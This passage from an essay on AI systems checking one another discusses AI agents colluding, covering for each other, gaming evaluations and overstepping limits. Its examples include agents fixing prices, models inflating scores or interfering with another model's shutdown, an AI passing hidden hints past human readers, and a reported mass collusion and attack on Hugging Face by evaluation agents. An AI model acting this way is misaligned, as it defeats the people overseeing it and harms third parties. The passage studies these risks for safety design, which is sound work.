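The form of the slowdown also affects how much power the leaders keep. If every developer stops for six months, the leaders stay as far ahead as they were. Anthropic is one of the leaders, so an equal pause would protect its position whatever Amodei's motives were. A fixed ceiling on capability would instead let companies below it keep working until they caught up. That would produce more counterweights to the leaders, but if the ceiling were set too high, it would also make dangerous capabilities more widely available.

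Companies that set the ceiling in private would be tempted to put it just above their own best models and to add testing rules that only they could afford. A public regulator that depended on them for advice could be tempted to do the same, but it would have to publish the rule, and excluded companies could challenge it in court.

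## AI systems as checks on one another

A court that hears such a challenge has to understand the AI it is ruling on. Judges can call experts, but if AI became far more capable than people, even experts might not understand what a system was doing. Some writers therefore propose that AI systems should watch and restrain one another, as rival firms and branches of government do.

In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that institutions already control other institutions, so perhaps "AI systems can control AI systems". In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him around 1990 to publish a fuller version. He did so decades later in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes how to get reliable answers from systems that nobody trusts individually. The science-fiction writer David Brin calls his own version reciprocal accountability.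 A text from the Foresight Institute traces the idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children*.

In *Gaming the Future*, Peterson and colleagues claim that civilisation is already a superintelligence. They want AI systems to join its network of voluntary exchange as small players that could restrain one another, so that no single system would need to have the right goals.

### One AI or many

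AI systems can check one another only if there are several of similar strength. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge contrasts a future in which one AI controls everything with one in which many AIs compete and cooperate. He leans towards expecting many, mainly because he doubts that a leading AI could improve itself fast enough to outpace the rest.

How far a leading developer can pull ahead through AI self-improvement depends on how long each round takes compared with its head start. If each round doubles a system's capability, a six-month lead allows one doubling when rounds take six months and two when they take three months. If rounds took a week, the same lead would allow 26 doublings, or a factor of about 67 million. Millidge thinks rounds will be slow as long as each one requires training a new model, which he says commonly takes three to six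 months. But he admits that an AI might learn to improve itself without retraining.

He sees some advantages in having many AIs. If the first one turns out badly, developers can learn from it and do better with the next, whereas they have to get a single all-powerful AI right the first time. Other AIs could also contain a rogue one, much as societies contain criminals, provided most of the other AIs are well behaved and attack isn't much easier than defence.

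Strong computer security would help stop a dangerous AI from sabotaging its rivals, but it would also stop a well-behaved AI from shutting down a dangerous one.

### Brin's mechanism

In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, Brin complains that people imagine only three futures for AI: a few companies and governments own it, it spreads everywhere in endless copies, or it merges into one ruler. He compares these to feudalism, chaos and despotism. He proposes instead that the most capable AIs be separate individuals of roughly equal strength, so that each can be held responsible for what it does.

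Each AI would have a registered name and a small identifying core in a particular piece of hardware, though most of its work could happen elsewhere. Customers or other AIs could check this core, like a driving licence, before doing business with the AI. Less capable systems would need a registered AI to vouch for them. An AI that lost its core, for example through a court case, would have to find another trusted host or offer an improved version of itself before anyone respectable would deal with it.

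In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) proposes that registered AIs compete to expose one another's wrongdoing, and earn memory, processing power or access to physical resources for stopping it. To keep any AI from growing too large, he would let those that grew and behaved well reproduce, but only by splitting into smaller ones. He admits that this part could be tricky and that some AIs will cheat.

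Brin's models are five kinds of organised competition among people.

| Arena | Who competes | Who mainly decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | Firms | Customers |
| Courts | Lawyers for each side | Judges and juries |
| Science | Researchers with rival theories | Experiments and other researchers |
| Democracy | Parties and candidates | Voters |
| Sport | Players and teams | Referees and the rules |

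In most of these, someone other than the competitors chooses the winner. A lawyer exposes the other side's lies because a judge may then rule for her client. Brin declines to design a court for AIs, though he wants people to keep helping to define bad behaviour.

Rewarding AI systems for accusing one another also encourages false accusations. Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrongful, and an AI watcher flags 99 per cent of wrongful actions and 1 per cent of innocent ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it correctly flags 99 and wrongly flags 999. Someone has to sort through these flags. If people can't follow the evidence, they have to leave the sorting to another AI, and their say in the outcome becomes a formality.

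Brin also thinks AIs can't be real rivals while a company or government controls them. But developers can't easily correct an AI they can't control. Under his plan, people would give up a check they have now for one nobody has tried. Brin (2026) calls reciprocal competition "really the only method that ever tamed human predators", which seems too strong, since upbringing and shared morals also restrain people.

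### What makes collusion difficult

AI systems can check one another only if they have different errors and aims, can detect one another's misconduct, and gain by reporting it. People must also keep some power over the result. The obvious danger is that the systems will cover up for one another. Drexler lists conditions that make such collusion easier or harder.

| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
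|---|---|---|
| Systems that must take part | Few | Many |
| Effect of one refusal | The scheme still works | The scheme fails |
| Histories and aims | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Only through a few chosen channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | One at a time, with little visible |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Withheld from some |

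Drexler thinks good engineering would lead to the right-hand column anyway. A company that wants reliable answers will ask several different models and have others criticise the results. In the organisation he proposes, competing models draft plans and people choose among them with the help of AI advisers. Specialised agents then carry out small steps while other systems monitor the budget and report back, so no system needs broad, lasting goals of its own.

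A small calculation shows why repetition matters. Suppose two AI auditors review each other's work every week. Each earns 3 points a week while they cover up for each other. An auditor that reports its partner earns 5 points that week, but afterwards each reports the other and both earn only 1. Covering up pays if the chance of working together again is at least

(*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*),

where *T* is the one-time gain from reporting, *R* the weekly gain from covering up and *P* what each earns after trust has broken down. Here that is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 50 per cent. Raising the reward for reporting to 11 points lifts the threshold to 80 per cent. Pairing each auditor with a stranger every week would remove the reason to cover up, as long as the strangers couldn't learn about each other's past.

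The conditions that help AIs collude also support honest cooperation. Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, argues that cooperation depends on roughly equal power, gains from trade, good communication, and memory of how others have behaved. Brin's registered identities would help AIs build reputations, but an AI known for keeping promises makes a good conspirator as well as a good business partner. Drexler's fixed models, which carry no memory from one problem to the next, would be harder to organise against people. But they would be less useful for work that takes months, so customers may prefer models that keep their memory, despite the greater risk.

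### Watching other machines

AIs may be better than people at catching other AIs' misbehavior. They can work as fast as the systems they check, and Millidge suggests they could read each other's internal states directly. *Gaming the Future* describes agents that publish their code so that others can prove how they will respond to an offer. Rival companies are unlikely to open their models to each other, but encryption might let an outside evaluator run a test without seeing the model.

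The same skills could help AIs hide things. *Gaming the Future* also describes an experiment in which de Witt and colleagues gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft and told it not to reveal the news, but allowed it to talk about the weather. When someone asked about investing in Microsoft, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon. People saw nothing odd, but a second AI understood the hint and changed its investment advice. Drexler's limits on communication would therefore have to cover what a message means as well as where it goes.

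### Copies and near-copies

Copies of one model are poor auditors of each other because they miss the same faults. Suppose an AI auditor misses 30 per cent of hidden faults. Five auditors with independent errors would together miss only 0.24 per cent, while five identical copies would still miss 30 per cent. If two-thirds of each auditor's misses came from a shared blind spot, the five would together miss about 20 per cent, and adding a hundred more with the same blind spot would hardly help.

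Using different developers' models to check one another helps less than one might expect, because the models often make the same mistakes. In 2025 Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies, probably because developers use similar training data and methods. A regulator who wanted independent AI auditors would have to measure how much their mistakes overlap, rather than rely on their coming from different companies.

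It may be easier to keep AI models from sharing aims than from sharing errors. Developers can give two models opposite tasks, for example by rewarding one only for finding faults in the other's work, so that it gains nothing by overlooking them. But if both models have the same blind spot, the reviewing model will still miss the faults that fall within it.

### The orangutan objection

Even perfect checks among AI systems might do nothing to protect people. Courts, markets and elections restrain powerful humans fairly well, but orangutans have gained little from them because they can't sue, vote or offer much in trade. People have cleared orangutans' forests through voluntary deals that benefited every party to them. AI systems could likewise restrain one another while dividing up land and energy that people need.

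Peterson and colleagues reply that even someone who is better at everything gains from trade. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still hires him, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. AIs might trade with people for the same reason.

But gains from trade don't guarantee a living. Suppose a person's work is worth $5 a day to the AIs, but the land and power that keep the person alive would earn the AIs $20 a day if used for a data centre. Trading with the person is better for the AIs than doing nothing, but taking the land and power is better still. The person is safe only if the AIs respect the person's property rights, and they may respect each other's rights only because each can fight back. People could also accept bad deals, because a much cleverer trader would know which mistakes they tend to make.

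A better reply is that people have an advantage orangutans never had, because they choose how to train the AIs and write the first rules. Millidge thinks developers don't all need to give AI the same values, as long as the values overlap enough that the AIs treat humans decently. AIs that care about people would then have a reason to join forces against one that doesn't. Human sympathy has similarly given orangutans legal protection and devoted campaigners. All three orangutan species are still critically endangered, so a little sympathy among the powerful may not be enough.

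According to this reply, people are safe because most AIs have good values, and the balance between AIs only stops the few that don't. Drexler's scheme relies less on good values because people choose the plans and the AIs have narrow jobs. It protects people as long as they actually choose the plans.

### Competition and harmful traits

Competition could also reduce the influence of AIs with good values, even if nobody corrupts them. An AI that spends some of its resources on people has less left for growth. Suppose two AIs start at the same size, and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other grows by 9 per cent because it helps people. The selfish AI is 2.5 times as large after 100 years and about 96 times as large after 500 years.

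Millidge has made this argument himself, but in his later talk he says that competition can also produce kindness. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, and anger helps a group by making its members punish cheats. He also notes that fierce competition among plankton has produced many species instead of one, partly because when one species becomes common, others benefit from specialising against it. On this view, AIs that compete for long enough might develop something like fairness.

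The argument is plausible for fairness among equals. Millidge himself says it depends on roughly equal power, and people may be much weaker than the AIs. Competition rewards qualities that help in dealing with useful partners or dangerous enemies, and people could end up as neither. He also suggests that AIs might merge instead of trading, which would remove the rivals meant to check each other.

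In 2025, El and Zou trained small language models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences and measured the effect on honesty. A 6.3 per cent gain in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. Real customers might notice more lies than simulated ones do. But the models learned whatever the audience rewarded, so AIs rewarded for persuasive accusations might learn to make deceptive ones.

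### Experiments on collusion and reporting

AI agents can also collude without being told to. In a study first released in 2024, the economists Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms. The models couldn't send each other messages, and their instructions didn't mention collusion, but prices settled above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went.

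In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs described a more open case. Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending-machine business in competition with three others, with instructions to do whatever it took to make money. It persuaded all three to fix prices, at $2.50 for most items and $3 for water. The firms all stood to gain at their customers' expense, and no one had offered them a reward for reporting the deal.

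Potter, Song and colleagues looked more directly at AI oversight in 2026. They gave models tasks such as scoring another model's work when a low score would lead to that model's shutdown. Some models inflated the score or interfered with the shutdown, although nobody had asked them to protect the other model. The situations were artificial, and a model might have been imitating loyalty from stories, but the motive hardly matters to an auditor if the score is false.

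In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the authorities or the press about serious fraud by its user when it had been instructed to act boldly. This is evidence that a model can report people, but it is little evidence about whether the same model would report a copy of itself.

### The Hugging Face attack

The largest known case of collusion among AI agents was not part of an experiment on collusion. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult test of hacking skill, and they were supposed to work separately. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

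One agent had set up the board. When its computing budget ran low, it handed its work to a new agent with more resources, which assigned jobs to the others. The group developed its own management rules. Without being asked, the agents created the kind of division of labour that makes human organisations effective.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the main outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed the messages and files as well as about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

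Most of Drexler's conditions for collusion were present. The agents had similar training and the same task, and once they had the board, they could talk freely and see what others were doing. The attack also didn't need every agent, since about 500 agents on the board didn't take part. The main obstacle was the separation between agents, and it failed. Brin's conditions were absent. One company ran all the agents and the test rewarded hacking, so an agent had little to gain by exposing the others.

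The 500 can't be counted as conscientious objectors, because some may have been busy with other jobs or have run out of computing time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If any agent objected, its objection didn't warn OpenAI in time.

This incident shows that agents from a single developer can organise on a large scale against their instructions, even when told to work separately, but it can't show how often this happens. The 700 attackers also aren't independent pieces of evidence, because they had similar training and read the same messages. Redwood Research estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity, so more than one model was involved, but they all came from OpenAI.

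The investigation was also narrow. Almost all its data came from 7 to 13 July, and the investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. But OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, which makes it less likely that the attack was an isolated accident. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one people get.

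Nobody knows whether agents from a rival developer would have raised the alarm. Researchers could find out by putting agents from several companies on the same task and comparing groups that are rewarded for reporting misconduct with groups that are not. They would need a sealed environment, and they would need to plant some harmless breaches to tell true reports from false ones. The test would be most realistic inside a company's own training runs, but few developers would welcome a competitor's AI there.
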